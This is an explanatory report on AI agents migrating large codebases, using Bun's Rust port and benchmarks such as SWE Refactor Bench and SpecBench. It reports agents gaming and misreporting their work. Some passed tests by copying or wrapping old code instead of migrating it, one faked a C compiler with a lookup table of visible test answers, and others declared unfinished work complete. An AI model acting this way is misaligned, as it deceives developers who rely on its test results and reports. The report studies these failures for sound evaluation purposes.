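Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published the best-known criticism of Bun's test evidence, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the day after Sumner's post. Kelley takes Sumner to be arguing that the test suite is good enough to catch everything, and asks why Bun then had "so many annoying bugs in the Zig code". The old program passed the same tests, so if they missed its bugs, they could also miss new ones in a million lines that nobody had reviewed.

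Sumner's own figures support this. He lists 128 bugs that occur in the last Zig version but not in the Rust one. The test suite had evidently missed them, and it also missed the port's 19 known regressions.

But the tests only had to show that the Rust version of Bun was no worse than the Zig version, which is easier than Kelley suggests. If the port keeps an old bug that the suite has always missed, users are no worse off. A post on the blog Made of Bugs compares good test suites to a ratchet, because programmers add a test whenever they fix a bug, and the test fails if the bug returns. A port could bring back any of the bugs that Bun's programmers had fixed over five years, and the suite is best at catching those.

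This testing is weakest at catching new kinds of mistakes. Kelley's objection holds on this point, because Bun's tests came from mistakes that people made in Zig, and agents translating Zig into Rust make different ones.

Kelley also overstates how much Sumner relied on the tests. Sumner bases his confidence on the tests, the agent reviewers and the practice of correcting the process, and he didn't consider these sufficient for a release when he merged the port. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), which draws on analysis by two AI models, defends the port mainly on these grounds. Bau takes a middle position, arguing that good testing can make up for unread code but is much harder than most programmers assume, because someone has to work out which hidden facts matter.

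Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether Bun's team was fuzzing the Zig version, which means feeding it random inputs to make it crash. Sumner says the team was already doing this around the clock. Kelley says the team told Zig's developers on calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Both could be true at different times, and neither post gives dates. Both writers have reasons to be partial. Sumner's employer sells the AI that did the port, as AkitaOnRails points out, and much of Kelley's post is about the breakdown of relations between the two projects.

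### What a comparison can miss

Some faults appear in a program's output only sometimes, or never. When a program does several things at once, the order of events varies between runs, and a bug may appear only in one particular order. If that order comes up once in 10,000 runs, a test that repeats the operation 1,000 times will miss the bug about 90% of the time. Testers are more likely to catch such bugs if they use tools that force unusual orders.

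Memory errors can also leave the output unchanged. A program that reads memory after freeing it often gets the right answer, because nothing has overwritten the old contents yet. Some tools check for such errors while the program runs. Bun's team runs its test suite with one, AddressSanitizer, on every commit, and uses another, Miri, on a growing part of the Rust code. AkitaOnRails notes that these tools check only the code that runs, and that Miri has limited support for calls into other languages, where Bun's Rust code is most exposed to memory errors.

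Performance needs to be measured separately from correctness. The last Zig version of Bun leaked about 3 MB each time it bundled one 60-module project. The output was right every time, so a test that bundled the project once would have passed. The leak became obvious only after many repetitions. After 2,000 builds, the Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB.

Security holes are difficult to find by comparing the two programs because attackers look for inputs that ordinary users never send. If the port copies a security hole from the old program, the two behave identically and the comparison misses it. A new hole shows up only if a test input triggers it. Fuzzing is the most practical way to look for these inputs. After merging the port, Bun's team added continuous fuzzing of all its parsers, the code that reads formats such as JSON and CSS. By July, 100 billion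 runs had led to around 15 pull requests with fixes, and a person reviewed each one.

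## How often a migration that passes every test is still wrong

In a real migration, nobody can count the mistakes that the tests missed. Researchers can come closer to a count in an experiment, by running many migrations and searching each result for mistakes much more thoroughly than a working team would. The largest experiment of this kind is SWE Refactor Bench, which Hong and colleagues published in August 2026. About two-thirds of the migrations there that had actually replaced the old code and passed every test still behaved differently from the original somewhere.

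### Twenty migrations, examined in three stages

Each of the 20 tasks is a complete open-source project that an agent has to move to a new technology. The projects total 867,062 lines and range from an 803-line upload server to the SQLite database, which has 358,006 lines. The agent gets the old code, the tools for building both versions, written instructions and 6 to 30 hours. It has no internet access or human help. It can run the original program any number of times but never sees the tests.

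Hong and colleagues used eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of them ran at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons, and the other four at one setting each, so there were 26 combinations. Each combination attempted every task once, making 520 runs. The researchers examined the results in three stages:

1. **Migration audit.** A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers between 5 and 10 questions about whether the new technology has replaced the old. It answers each question three times and the majority counts. One failed question disqualifies the run.
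2. **Fixed tests.** The new program has to pass every one of the task's checks, whose expected answers come from running the original. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 tasks.
3. **Agent verifiers.** Six agents get both versions and an hour each to find a difference. Five search an assigned area, such as the files in the finished package, and the sixth can look anywhere. To reject a migration, an agent must produce a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the new version.

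### Passing the tests without migrating

When a programmer fixes a bug, at least one test fails before the change and passes afterwards, so passing that test is evidence that the programmer did something. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 ordinary programming tasks, uses such tests, so an untouched repository scores 0. Passing tests don't provide this evidence in a migration, because the old program already passes every test whose expected answers come from it, and an agent that changes nothing gets a full score.

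Thirty of the 520 runs passed every fixed test but failed the audit. They made up a quarter of the 118 runs with perfect test scores. Hong and colleagues describe several forms of false or incomplete migration, using C and Rust as the example:

- **Copied:** the agent puts the old C code in a new file and changes only the file's suffix.
- **Wrapped:** a thin layer of Rust passes every call to the old C code, which still does the work.
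- **Half done:** the agent rewrites some functions, while others still call the old ones.
- **Transliterated:** the agent rewrites everything in Rust but copies the C program's design statement by statement, including its manual memory management.

Engineers could reasonably disagree about the last one. All five perfect test scores on cmark, a C program that converts Markdown text into web pages and other formats, came from transliterations. In one of them, by Claude Opus 5, all 4,184 checks passed and no C was left in the build. The auditing model still rejected it because the unsafe Rust managed memory by hand, as the C had, so the port lacked the safety that was the reason for moving to Rust. Bun's port also followed the old code closely, by Sumner's choice. A team should decide before the work starts whether it would accept a transliteration.

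Wrappers can be hard to recognise. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a US defence research programme. A team's translation contained a safe Rust function and an unsafe wrapper around it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function. Okhravi and colleagues say that telling such a wrapper from a legitimate one takes judgement and can't be automated with simple rules. Some benchmarks ban wrappers outright. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and the rules forbid wrapping the supplied program, according to Vals AI.

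The tests can also become weaker during the migration. The original tests for *qsort*, a small C sorting program, ran 21 assertions. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) reports that the translations by four earlier tools ran only 10. They passed all 10, so a summary of failures would have shown none.

A person can do most of a migration audit quickly. For cmark, an auditor can use a file search and the build log to check whether any C source remains, whether the build still compiles C or links a prebuilt copy of the old program, and whether users get the tested code by default. Checking whether the new code is really the implementation takes longer, because somebody has to read some of it.

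For a large program, the auditor also needs to know whether anything is missing. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a port that looks finished but lacks required behaviour "silently unfinished". The researchers argue that an agent that writes both the port and its tests can overlook the same requirement in both. In their system, a separate agent that can't edit the code compares the components of the old program with those of the new one. If a component has no counterpart, or only a stub, the system puts it back on the list of work. An approver could read such a list in minutes, and would have seen in it the stubs that Bun's agents left while trying to make the code compile.

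CodeMeepo's port of a production background service passed all 105 of its independent tests, while a port by an earlier system using the same model passed 53. The two systems differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the search for missing parts contributed.

### From 520 runs to 28

The table follows the runs through the three stages. A "clean" result here is one that passed both the audit and every fixed test.

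| Kind of migration | Runs | Passed the audit | Clean | Survived all six verifiers | Clean results with a hidden difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 | 82% |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 | 76% |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 | 44% |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 | 67% |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 | 68% |

Of the 340 runs that actually migrated the code, 252 failed at least one fixed test. But more than half of the 340 passed at least 99% of their checks, and 18 runs in the whole experiment failed exactly one check.

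A single failure could still matter to users. Four models that moved a website from Vue to React passed all but one of 21,769 checks. The old site redirected `/` to `/#/` and used that form for all its addresses, but the new one didn't, so every existing bookmark and shared link would have broken. Five models that changed the build system of a Python package failed one check out of 381 because the package's description came out empty, which would have left its public download page blank.

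The verifiers then found a difference in 60 of the 88 clean results, taking a median of 17 minutes. Accepting every run that passed all the fixed tests would therefore have been right for 28 of 118 runs, or 24%.

A stronger set of verifiers would probably have accepted fewer than 28. Two of the six used Claude Opus 5 and found differences in 55.7% and 53.4% of the clean results. The other four used weaker models and found differences in 21.6% to 26.1%. Without the two Opus verifiers, 46 migrations would have been accepted. The two Opus verifiers had different instructions and effort settings, but their results were only about two percentage points apart. A team that wants this kind of check should therefore pay for the best model available before it worries about the wording of the prompt.

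### Two differences that the tests missed

ChartMuseum is a server that stores software packages. A client can upload a package either through a web form or as a raw file, and the server chooses between two handlers by looking at a line of the request called the Content-Type header. Agents moved ChartMuseum from one Go web framework, Gin, to another, chi. Suppose that a client sends this header, with a space before the semicolon:

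`multipart/form-data ; boundary=abc`

The original code keeps everything before the first space or semicolon. That leaves `multipart/form-data`, so it uses the form handler. One migrated version cuts only at the semicolon and keeps the space before it, so the result no longer matches and the upload goes to the handler for raw files. Clients usually leave out that space, and then both versions do the same thing.

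The other example comes from go-yaml, which reads YAML configuration files. Agents ported it from Go to Zig. The original uses Go's standard date parser, which accepts a comma as well as a full stop before fractions of a second, so it reads `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a time. The Zig version read the same value as ordinary text, so a program expecting a time would have received the wrong type of value.

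In both cases, the lost behaviour belonged to a framework or library that the old program used. The agents could have translated every line of the project's own code correctly and still lost it, and a reviewer comparing the two versions side by side could easily have missed the loss. Before a migration, it helps to list the old program's libraries and test the unusual inputs that each one accepts.

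A team might decide that neither of these two differences matters. Hong and colleagues count every difference within the task's scope equally, so 68% is the share of clean results with at least one such difference, serious or not.

### Which kinds of migration went wrong

In a build-system migration, the agent leaves most of the program's own code alone, so the tests of that code usually pass. The hidden differences are in things the fixed tests don't check. When agents moved the Java library Gson from Maven to Gradle, 13 results passed all the fixed tests, but the verifiers found a difference in every one.

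Framework migrations look the safest in the table mostly because of one program, the 803-line upload server. It accounts for 9 of the 14 framework migrations that survived, and for 9 of the 30 runs that passed the tests without migrating. In the other six framework tasks, 5 of 12 clean results survived.

Ports between languages did worst overall. Four of the 182 runs survived, and three of those were from JavaScript to TypeScript, which is largely JavaScript with added types. The other six tasks involved languages that differ much more, such as C and Java, and only one of their 156 runs survived, a port of go-yaml to Zig. Neither of the two ports to Rust produced a clean result.

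### How far these results apply to real migrations

The overall success rate of 28 in 520 is weak evidence of what a team can achieve with agents. A single wrong answer in more than 20,000 disqualified a run, whereas an engineer would have had the agent fix it, and someone in Sumner's position would have corrected the instructions and tried again. The runs also include weak models and low effort settings.

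The 60 hidden differences are harder to attribute to the lack of supervision. Those runs had perfect test scores, so an engineer watching only the tests would have had no reason to intervene.

Four tasks, none of them a port between languages, produced 61 of the 88 clean results. The verifiers found a difference in 42 of those 61 (69%) and in 18 of the other 27 (67%), so the overall rate doesn't depend on those four tasks. With only 88 results, it could still easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

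Scores for individual models are less reliable because each combination attempted each task only once. Claude Opus 5 scored 47.0 out of 100 at its second-highest effort setting and 31.0 at the highest, and some of that gap is probably due to chance.

Using a model as the auditor seems to have had little effect on the results. Two software engineering researchers who hadn't worked on the benchmark judged 156 runs from six tasks without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 140 (89.7%). In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter than the researchers. Most of those 14 runs also failed the fixed tests, so accepting the human verdicts would have added at most two clean results.

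The models are no longer the best available. Newer ones have been tested on other difficult programming tasks, though these aren't wholesale migrations. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full marks in all five attempts. In *SWE-CoWork* (2026), where agents have to collect requirements from simulated colleagues, the two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that measured new work but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives agents chains of 5 to 15 large tasks, each building on the code from the last, and the best of nine models solved 18.5%.

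Like the older models in SWE Refactor Bench, these newer models often get most of a large job right but get all of it right much less often. They would probably produce more clean migrations than the older models. They should also be better at finding mistakes when used as verifiers, so the share of clean migrations with a known difference may fall more slowly than the number of mistakes.

### When agents can see the tests

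SWE Refactor Bench was stricter than real work in one respect. Its agents never saw the fixed tests, while Bun's agents worked through the failing tests until none were left. An agent that can see a test can write code that passes that test and little else.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much difference this makes. Agents built 30 programs from scratch, from a reader for the JSON data format to an operating system. They could see and run tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features without adding any requirements. The researchers calculated the gap

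Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests. With Anthropic's Claude Code, Δ was between 43 and 48 percentage points. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each command, and the pieces couldn't work together when a query combined several commands.

Outright cheating was rare, but one agent that was supposed to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between attempts discarded that version because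 it scored lower on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is misleading for the database, where the agent may simply have designed the program badly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) more usefully calls any wrong program that passes the tests a false positive, and reserves "reward hacking" for false positives in which the agent actively exploits information about the tests.

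In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Migrations may do better, because an agent can run the old program to see how features should work together. The models were also older than those in SWE Refactor Bench.

Showing the agents more tests didn't reliably help. When they could also see tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. It is safer to hold some tests back, as Okhravi and colleagues do when evaluating translation tools. A team with a large test suite could hide a tenth of it from the agents and run that tenth only at the end. If the code scores clearly lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, the visible score overstates how well the migrated code works.

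### Agents that report unfinished work as complete

An agent's own report is weaker evidence than a test result. In *SWE-CoWork*, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent submitted its work as complete but hidden tests still failed.

Asking another agent to confirm the report may not help much. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a small research project tested this on code from its own product. The researchers took a finished restructuring, removed one check the program was supposed to make, and asked agents to verify the work. When the code had only moved to new files, agents restored the missing check in all 36 sessions. On a real rewrite of 2,782 lines, agents using 12 models restored it in 8 of 74 sessions, and they often declared the work complete.

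Agents also succeeded in all 11 sessions on a rewrite in which each old check had one matching rule in the new code. This suggests that they find omissions by matching old code to new, which supports ports like Bun's that keep the old structure. The evidence is thin, however. assay states that the experiment didn't isolate this factor, and all the code came from one company.

### Why small programs do so much better

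Agents translate small programs very well. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, examined model-written Rust versions of 519 C programs, typically about 100 lines long, from the collection used to test VERT. They compiled both versions into the same lower-level language. AI agents then tried to prove that the Rust program can never do anything that the C program couldn't. A proof checker verified each proof, so nobody had to trust the agents' reasoning.

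This method proved 486 translations correct for all inputs and found three with errors that two earlier tools couldn't detect. It left the remaining 30 undecided. On average, each translation took about 23 minutes and cost $2.91.

Three mistakes in 489 settled cases is 0.6%, but small error rates add up in a large program. Suppose that an agent translates a 20,000-line program as 200 pieces of 100 lines, and that each piece independently has a 0.6% chance of being wrong. The chance that every piece is right is

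0.994²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

so about 70% of such ports would contain at least one mistake. The real figure could be higher, since the 30 undecided programs may include more mistakes and the pieces of a real program share data and depend on each other. Testing and repair would push it down again.

Results for slightly larger programs are also encouraging. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) describes three COBOL programs of 430 to 4,114 lines that were ported to Java. Agents searched for inputs that would reach COBOL code that earlier tests had missed, and the Java version matched the original in every accepted test. The tests still missed about 8% of the branches in one program, an internal company system.

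## Defects found after a migration was merged

In a real migration, many of the mistakes that the tests missed are found only when somebody's program breaks. Outsiders can follow this in Bun because its developers label regressions in their release notes and publish the code that fixes them. On 8 July 2026, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner reported 19 known regressions from the port, all fixed by then, and explained how four happened.

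### Four of the 19 regressions

One regression, caused by an assertion in the program's code, broke hot reloading, which updates a web page as soon as its developer saves a file. Programmers usually compile a debug build with extra checks for themselves and a faster release build for users. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the code inside its brackets runs in both builds. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks similar, but the compiler removes it from release builds, along with the code inside its brackets.

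In this case the code in the brackets added a file to the hot-reloading server's records, and the line then checked the file's position there. The release build of the Rust version left out both steps, and some projects that used the React framework failed with an obscure error. The debug build still worked, so a developer who tried to reproduce the failure there would not have seen it.

A second mistake could crash Bun when it read UTF-16 text. This format stores text in two-byte units, so data with an odd number of bytes has one left over, perhaps because a download stopped early. Bun's Zig code ignored the leftover byte. The Rust function that replaced it panics on an odd length, which stops the whole program. One damaged upload could have taken down a server that read files this way. The fix drops the odd byte before calling the function.

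The temporary number that an agent left in the code caused another crash. Bun keeps the long filenames it meets in a main list, and when that is full, in overflow blocks. Each block should have held 2,048 names, but the placeholder made it 64. The limits that Sumner gives fit the formula

limit = 8,192 + 4,095 × block size

which comes to 8,394,752 names with the right block size and 270,272 with the placeholder. Some real projects had more than 270,272.

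The fourth regression was cosmetic. The command `bun update -i`, which lists packages that have newer versions, showed the package `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. Bun's programmers write markers such as `<r>` in their messages, and Bun replaces these with the codes that control colour in a terminal. The Zig version replaced them during compilation, before the package name was inserted, but the Rust version replaced them at runtime, after inserting the name. The name was a clickable link that ended in a backslash, which interfered with the search for markers and left a stray "r" on the screen. The same mistake could have altered any inserted text that contained a marker.

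### Code that looks the same in both languages

Sumner says that most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. The assertion is the clearest example. The text formatting is another, since both versions call a function named `pretty` with almost the same message. The placeholder was a different kind of mistake, and searching for the agents' comments about unfinished work would have found it.

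False friends are hard to catch by comparing the old and new code side by side, as Sumner and the agent reviewers did for much of the port, because the lines look the same. Knowing how the two languages differ helps more. Someone who knows about `debug_assert!` can search for every use of it and check whether any have side effects. That could take only an afternoon, even in a very large program.

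A team porting a program from Zig to Rust can start with Bun's examples. Other pairs of languages also have features that look equivalent but behave differently. For example, Python's `round(2.5)` returns 2, while JavaScript's `Math.round(2.5)` returns 3. A team can list these differences in its rulebook before the agents start and add a test for each one.

### How a port can expose an old bug

The filename crash also involved a mistake from the Zig version. When the list ran out of overflow blocks, the code tried to use a position one past the end of the array. Triggering this in the Zig version required storing about 8.4 million long filenames. The port copied the mistake, and the placeholder made it possible for ordinary large projects to trigger it.

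The port also changed what happened next. Bounds checks test whether a position lies inside an array before the program uses it. Bun's Zig releases for macOS and Linux left these checks out for speed, so the old program would have overwritten the adjacent memory and perhaps carried on with damaged data. Rust keeps the checks in release builds, so the new program stopped. On Windows, where the Zig release kept its checks, the old program would have stopped too.

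A port to a safer language can therefore increase the number of crashes that users report while reducing memory corruption. Crashes are easier for developers to deal with because they happen at the faulty line, whereas overwritten memory may cause trouble minutes later in an unrelated part of the program. But a user whose project worked last week sees only a new crash, and Sumner reasonably counts it among the port's regressions.

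### What the numbers 19 and 128 mean

The 19 regressions are the faults that people had met and recognised in eight weeks, before any stable release contained the Rust code, so they are weak evidence of how many faults the code contained. They amount to one per 53,000 lines of the port, which would be an extraordinarily low rate for any software if 19 were the full count.

Sumner also reports 11 rounds of review with Claude Code Security, an Anthropic product, and says the team dealt with the findings. He doesn't say how many findings there were, how serious they were, or whether any are included in the count of 19.

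Subtracting the 19 regressions from the 128 old bugs that Sumner lists as fixed does not show how many bugs the port removed overall, because users had been finding faults in the Zig version for years and few had yet tried the Rust version. Neither number reflects severity, and the fixed bugs range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour.

The translation alone fixed only some of the 128. Rust's automatic clean-up removed several leaks in error-handling code, but other fixes took further work. The team had to improve its leak detector before it could track down leaks like the one that lost about 3 MB per build. An earlier attempt to fix that leak in Zig was never merged because the developers weren't confident in it without automatic clean-up, so the move to Rust made the repair easier to trust.

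A fair comparison of the two versions would require counting the new faults found in each version every month, with similar numbers of users. The July figures do show that early users hadn't run into many new faults, which was a real possibility because nobody had read all of the million lines.

### Regressions in the stable release

The stable release on 20 August brought in many more users. Fifteen days later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) announced fixes for 202 issues and labelled 15 faults as regressions in 1.4.0.

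| Feature | What went wrong in 1.4.0 | Did the user see an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests with a time limit of 4 seconds or less | Bun gave up too early | Yes |
| Web replies that arrive during an upload | The end of the reply could go missing | Yes |
| Web requests with a custom certificate check | Bun opened a new connection every time | No |
| WebSocket connections accepted after a wait | The connection failed | Yes |
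| Hostnames that a VPN provides, on macOS | Bun couldn't find them | Yes |
| Network connections left in the background | The program exited before connecting | No |
| Deleting a folder and its contents with `fs.rmdir` | Bun refused | Yes |
| Strict comparison of objects with different prototypes | The comparison failed | Yes |
| Worker threads alongside the library happy-dom | The worker failed to start | Yes |
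| Converting an array that contains itself to text | The conversion failed | Yes |
| Windows programs whose names end in `.com` | Bun couldn't find them | Yes |
| Bundling with certain plugins | Needed code was missing | Yes, when the bundle ran |
| Bundling certain unused classes | The bundle was too large | No |
| Building an executable from a Windows folder under Linux (WSL2) | The build failed | Yes |
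| Building an executable without naming an output folder | The file ended up in a different folder | No |

The notes don't show which of these defects came from the port. Version 1.4.0 also had rewritten modules for web traffic and a different memory allocator for its JavaScript engine, and Jarred and colleagues say it fixed over 2,900 issues, so many other changes could have caused them. The array fault is probably unrelated to the port, because arrays are part of JavaScriptCore, Bun's C++ engine, which the agents didn't translate.

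Running the failing example on the last build before the merge and the first build after it can show where a defect came from. If the example fails only on the later build, the migration either caused the defect or exposed it. If it works on both, the defect came from a later change, and if it fails on both, the defect is older than the migration.

The single merge makes this test easy. If a port were split across 128 pull requests, as GitHub's was, a developer would have to find the one that caused the defect, but a binary search would take only about seven tests.

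Going by the labels alone, the port had caused between 19 and about 33 known regressions by early September. Some unlabelled fixes may also have corrected mistakes from the port.

Five of the 15 entries name a package that broke. The 1.4 release notes list two of those packages, testcontainers and happy-dom, as working better with Bun. The release had fixed one problem with each package but introduced another. Running the test suites of popular packages on the new program before release would be a good way to look for such faults, because package authors use Bun in ways its own developers may not think of.

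*Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026), released the day after version 1.4.1, fixed two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced. One gave two variables the same name, which stopped programs using the web framework Elysia from loading. The other was a memory leak. Both came from new work and are an ordinary risk of releasing quickly.

Version 1.4.2 also fixed a crash in `bun install` that occurred with the message "range end index out of range" when a stored package record didn't match the package's name. Rust's bounds checks produce that message. The bug may be another old mistake that the checks turned into a crash, but the notes don't give its origin.

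### Memory and security faults

Some of the other fixes in 1.4.1 are for memory faults, which the port was meant to reduce. When a program passed certain data from a native add-on to another thread, Bun could free memory that was still in use. On Windows, closing the program's input while Bun was waiting to read from it could corrupt memory. Neither fix is labelled as a regression, so both faults may be older than the port, but they were still present after it.

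The same release changed how Bun verifies a server's identity. Bun used to check the server's certificate against the `Host` header, which the application can set, rather than against the address it was connecting to. If an application copied this header from a user's request, the user could influence which name Bun checked. The release notes call the old behaviour an insecure default and urge developers of such applications to upgrade. The old behaviour matched that of one of Node.js's modules, so it appears to have been a design decision rather than a translation mistake.

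*Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) followed on 10 October with fixes for another 166 issues. The number of fixes is a poor measure of a program's quality because it depends heavily on how many developers or agents are working on the program. Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Bun's automated account made 15,800 commits in one month and Sumner made 790. A project with that capacity can close hundreds of old issues in a few weeks, so the total doesn't show whether the issues were old or new.

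Version 1.4.3 also introduced a TypeScript type checker, which Bun's developers had ported from Microsoft's Go version. It passes all 51,210 conformance tests that they run, but this time they didn't consider tests sufficient. They deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects, ran both type checkers on them, and required the errors to match in file, line, column and error code. Sumner's account of the runtime port doesn't describe such a comparison.

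### Changes that Bun made on purpose

Some programs stopped working in Bun 1.4 because its developers had deliberately changed how Bun behaves. The Japanese developer blog エンジニアノート, in *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), describes moving two small projects from version 1.3 to 1.4. Four things broke, and the author confirmed each one by running the same code on versions 1.3.14 and 1.4.4:

- The function `res.writeHeader()` no longer exists. Bun now follows version 26 of Node.js, which removed it.
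- Reading from a paused data stream returns one piece at a time, where it used to return everything that had arrived.
- Text from a C library no longer includes the memory address that a program may need in order to free it.
- Bun refuses to start if its settings file contains text without quotation marks, which it used to tolerate.

The author fixed all four by editing a few lines and refers readers to Bun's official list of breaking changes. None of them looks like a translation mistake, so they shouldn't be counted against the agents. But two can do damage without an error message. A program that relies on a single read to return a whole stream will lose the rest of the data, and a program that can no longer find a memory address may leak memory.

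Deliberate changes also make a migration harder to judge. When a program breaks after the upgrade, its owner has to work out whether Bun's developers intended the change, the port caused it, or it came from other new work. If a release contains only the port, users can report any difference as a mistake. Bun's developers had good reason to include three months of other work, since the port replaced a release that users were already waiting for. As a result, though, outsiders can't tell how many faults the port introduced.

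### Which faults take longest to surface

GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in order, so the numbers roughly indicate when each of Sumner's four examples came up. The port was number 30412. The hot-reloading failure is 30678, the stray letter is 30693, the crash on an odd byte is 31188, and the filename limit is 31503. Anyone using the affected feature could see the first two defects, but the crashes needed damaged data or an enormous project, so one would expect them to be found later. Four cases aren't enough to establish a pattern, and some of the numbers may refer to the fix rather than the first complaint.

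The time until the first report depends on how many people use the new version, how many of them meet the fault, and how many of those notice it and take the trouble to report it. If u new users start each week, a share q of them meet the fault, and a share s of those report it, the average wait is

1 / (u × q × s) weeks

Suppose 50,000 people upgrade each week and one in 5,000 of them, or ten people a week, encounters a certain fault. If the fault is a crash and one in ten reports it, the first report arrives after about a week. If the fault only makes the program use more memory, perhaps one in a thousand will work out the cause and report it. The first report then arrives after about 100 weeks, although the fault affects just as many people.

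Users saw an error in 11 of the 15 regressions that version 1.4.1 fixed. That share may overstate how many of the port's faults produce errors, because those are the faults users report within two weeks. The four silent regressions were an early exit, repeated connections, oversized bundles and a file in the wrong folder. Users would notice the early exit and the misplaced file fairly soon, but could put up with the other two for a long time.

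Wrong answers that look reasonable are worse than obvious ones. A bug in Ubuntu's new `date` command stopped automatic updates without any message, and an agent could easily make a similar mistake. Security holes may also stay hidden for years, since an attacker who finds one has no reason to report it.

A team can find some of these faults sooner by measuring things that users don't report, such as memory use, the number of open connections and the size of output files. These are easy to record for the old and new versions, and an unexplained rise in any of them deserves investigation.

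### What project owners report

Most public information about the port's defects comes from the people who carried it out. Sumner disclosed more than he had to, including the mistakes in the code and their fixes, but he chose which four regressions to explain. He also quotes a Prisma engineer who had run into memory leaks and a connection pool that couldn't recover after a pause, and who said the Rust version handled both "perfectly". This is useful evidence about those two faults, but the post was less likely to include a customer who had a bad experience.

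The notes for Bun's stable release mention the port in one sentence of the introduction and give it two more sentences and a link to Sumner's post elsewhere. Willison observed that they downplayed the port and led with new features. Later release notes label regressions by version, so users can tell whether they need to upgrade but not whether the port caused the regression.

Critics can be selective too. Piirainen, a Bun user who had moved all development work to it, collected the developers' promises about when version 1.4 would be released. On 24 June they said it would come out on 7 July, but it was more than six weeks late. Piirainen blames many lingering problems from the rewrite but doesn't name a specific defect. Adding features could equally have caused the delay, and this release had a great many.

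Owners of private code can report even more selectively, because outsiders can't check. Mindstone reported no regressions, but readers can't tell whether the migration caused none or nobody looked carefully for them.

Figures on how often projects accept agents' code don't measure later defects either, because maintainers decide before users can find any faults. Researchers have to follow the merged code for months and count how often someone reverts it, repairs it or finds a security hole in it. They also need human-written changes of similar size from the same parts of the same projects for comparison, since heavily used code gets more bug reports whoever wrote it.

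Project owners could make their records much more useful with little extra work. For each fault they fix after a migration, they could note when it first appeared and whether it was a translation mistake, an old bug that the new code exposed, or a result of later work. Bun's developers already link each fix in their notes to the code that made it, so they could readily gather much of this information.

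## Releasing the new program in stages

Some faults appear only when people outside the team use the program. In a staged release, the team keeps the old version ready and gives the new one to a few users first, so that a fault harms fewer people before someone notices it.

### Why merging and releasing are separate decisions

A team can reasonably merge the new program on weaker evidence than it would want for a release, as Sumner did with Bun. A merge mainly affects developers, while a release affects users, who may lose work or money if the program behaves incorrectly.

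If a team waits to merge the new program until it is ready for release, someone has to repeat in the new code every change that colleagues make to the old code in the meantime.

Teams that deploy every merge within minutes can still choose separately when users get the new code by using a feature flag, a setting that determines which version handles a request. They merge and deploy the new code with the flag off, turn the flag on for the users they choose, and turn it off if something goes wrong.

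### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the service sends a copy of each real request to the new program, while users still receive the old program's answers. Software compares the two answers and records the differences. In 2016 GitHub published a library for this called Scientist, which runs both the old and new code in a live program and always returns the old result.

Anthropic used its existing Python service to check the Rust version of its Messages API. Teams of agents found and fixed the differences between the two. Traffic had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024, so even a rare difference could have affected many requests. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026), the Rust version needed months of testing and human review before it was ready for customers.

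Requests that change something need special care, because if both programs charge a customer's card, the customer pays twice. The new program should work on a copy of the database and record the payments and emails it would have sent instead of sending them. The team can then compare those records too.

The main measurement in a shadow run is the share of requests for which the old and new programs' answers differ without explanation. Any such difference should keep the new program from reaching users until someone has found the cause. Rollback means turning off the copying of requests to the new program, since no user has received an answer from it. A shadow run can still do some harm, for example by slowing down a server that both versions share.

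### Internal use and canary releases

Next, the company's own staff use the new version for real work. They notice problems that comparing answers would miss, such as a slow start or a confusing error message, and they know where to report them. A crash that loses someone's work should stop the rollout. Rolling back means reinstalling the old version. But staff are few and tend to use similar machines. At ten sessions a day each, 200 staff would need 150 days to reach 300,000 sessions.

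In a canary release, a small share of ordinary users, perhaps 1%, gets the new version. The service should choose them at random, because volunteers may differ from everyone else, and should keep each user on the same version. The team compares the crashes, errors, response times and memory use of the two groups. It should also measure whether people finish what they came to do, since a payment button that does nothing when clicked produces no errors.

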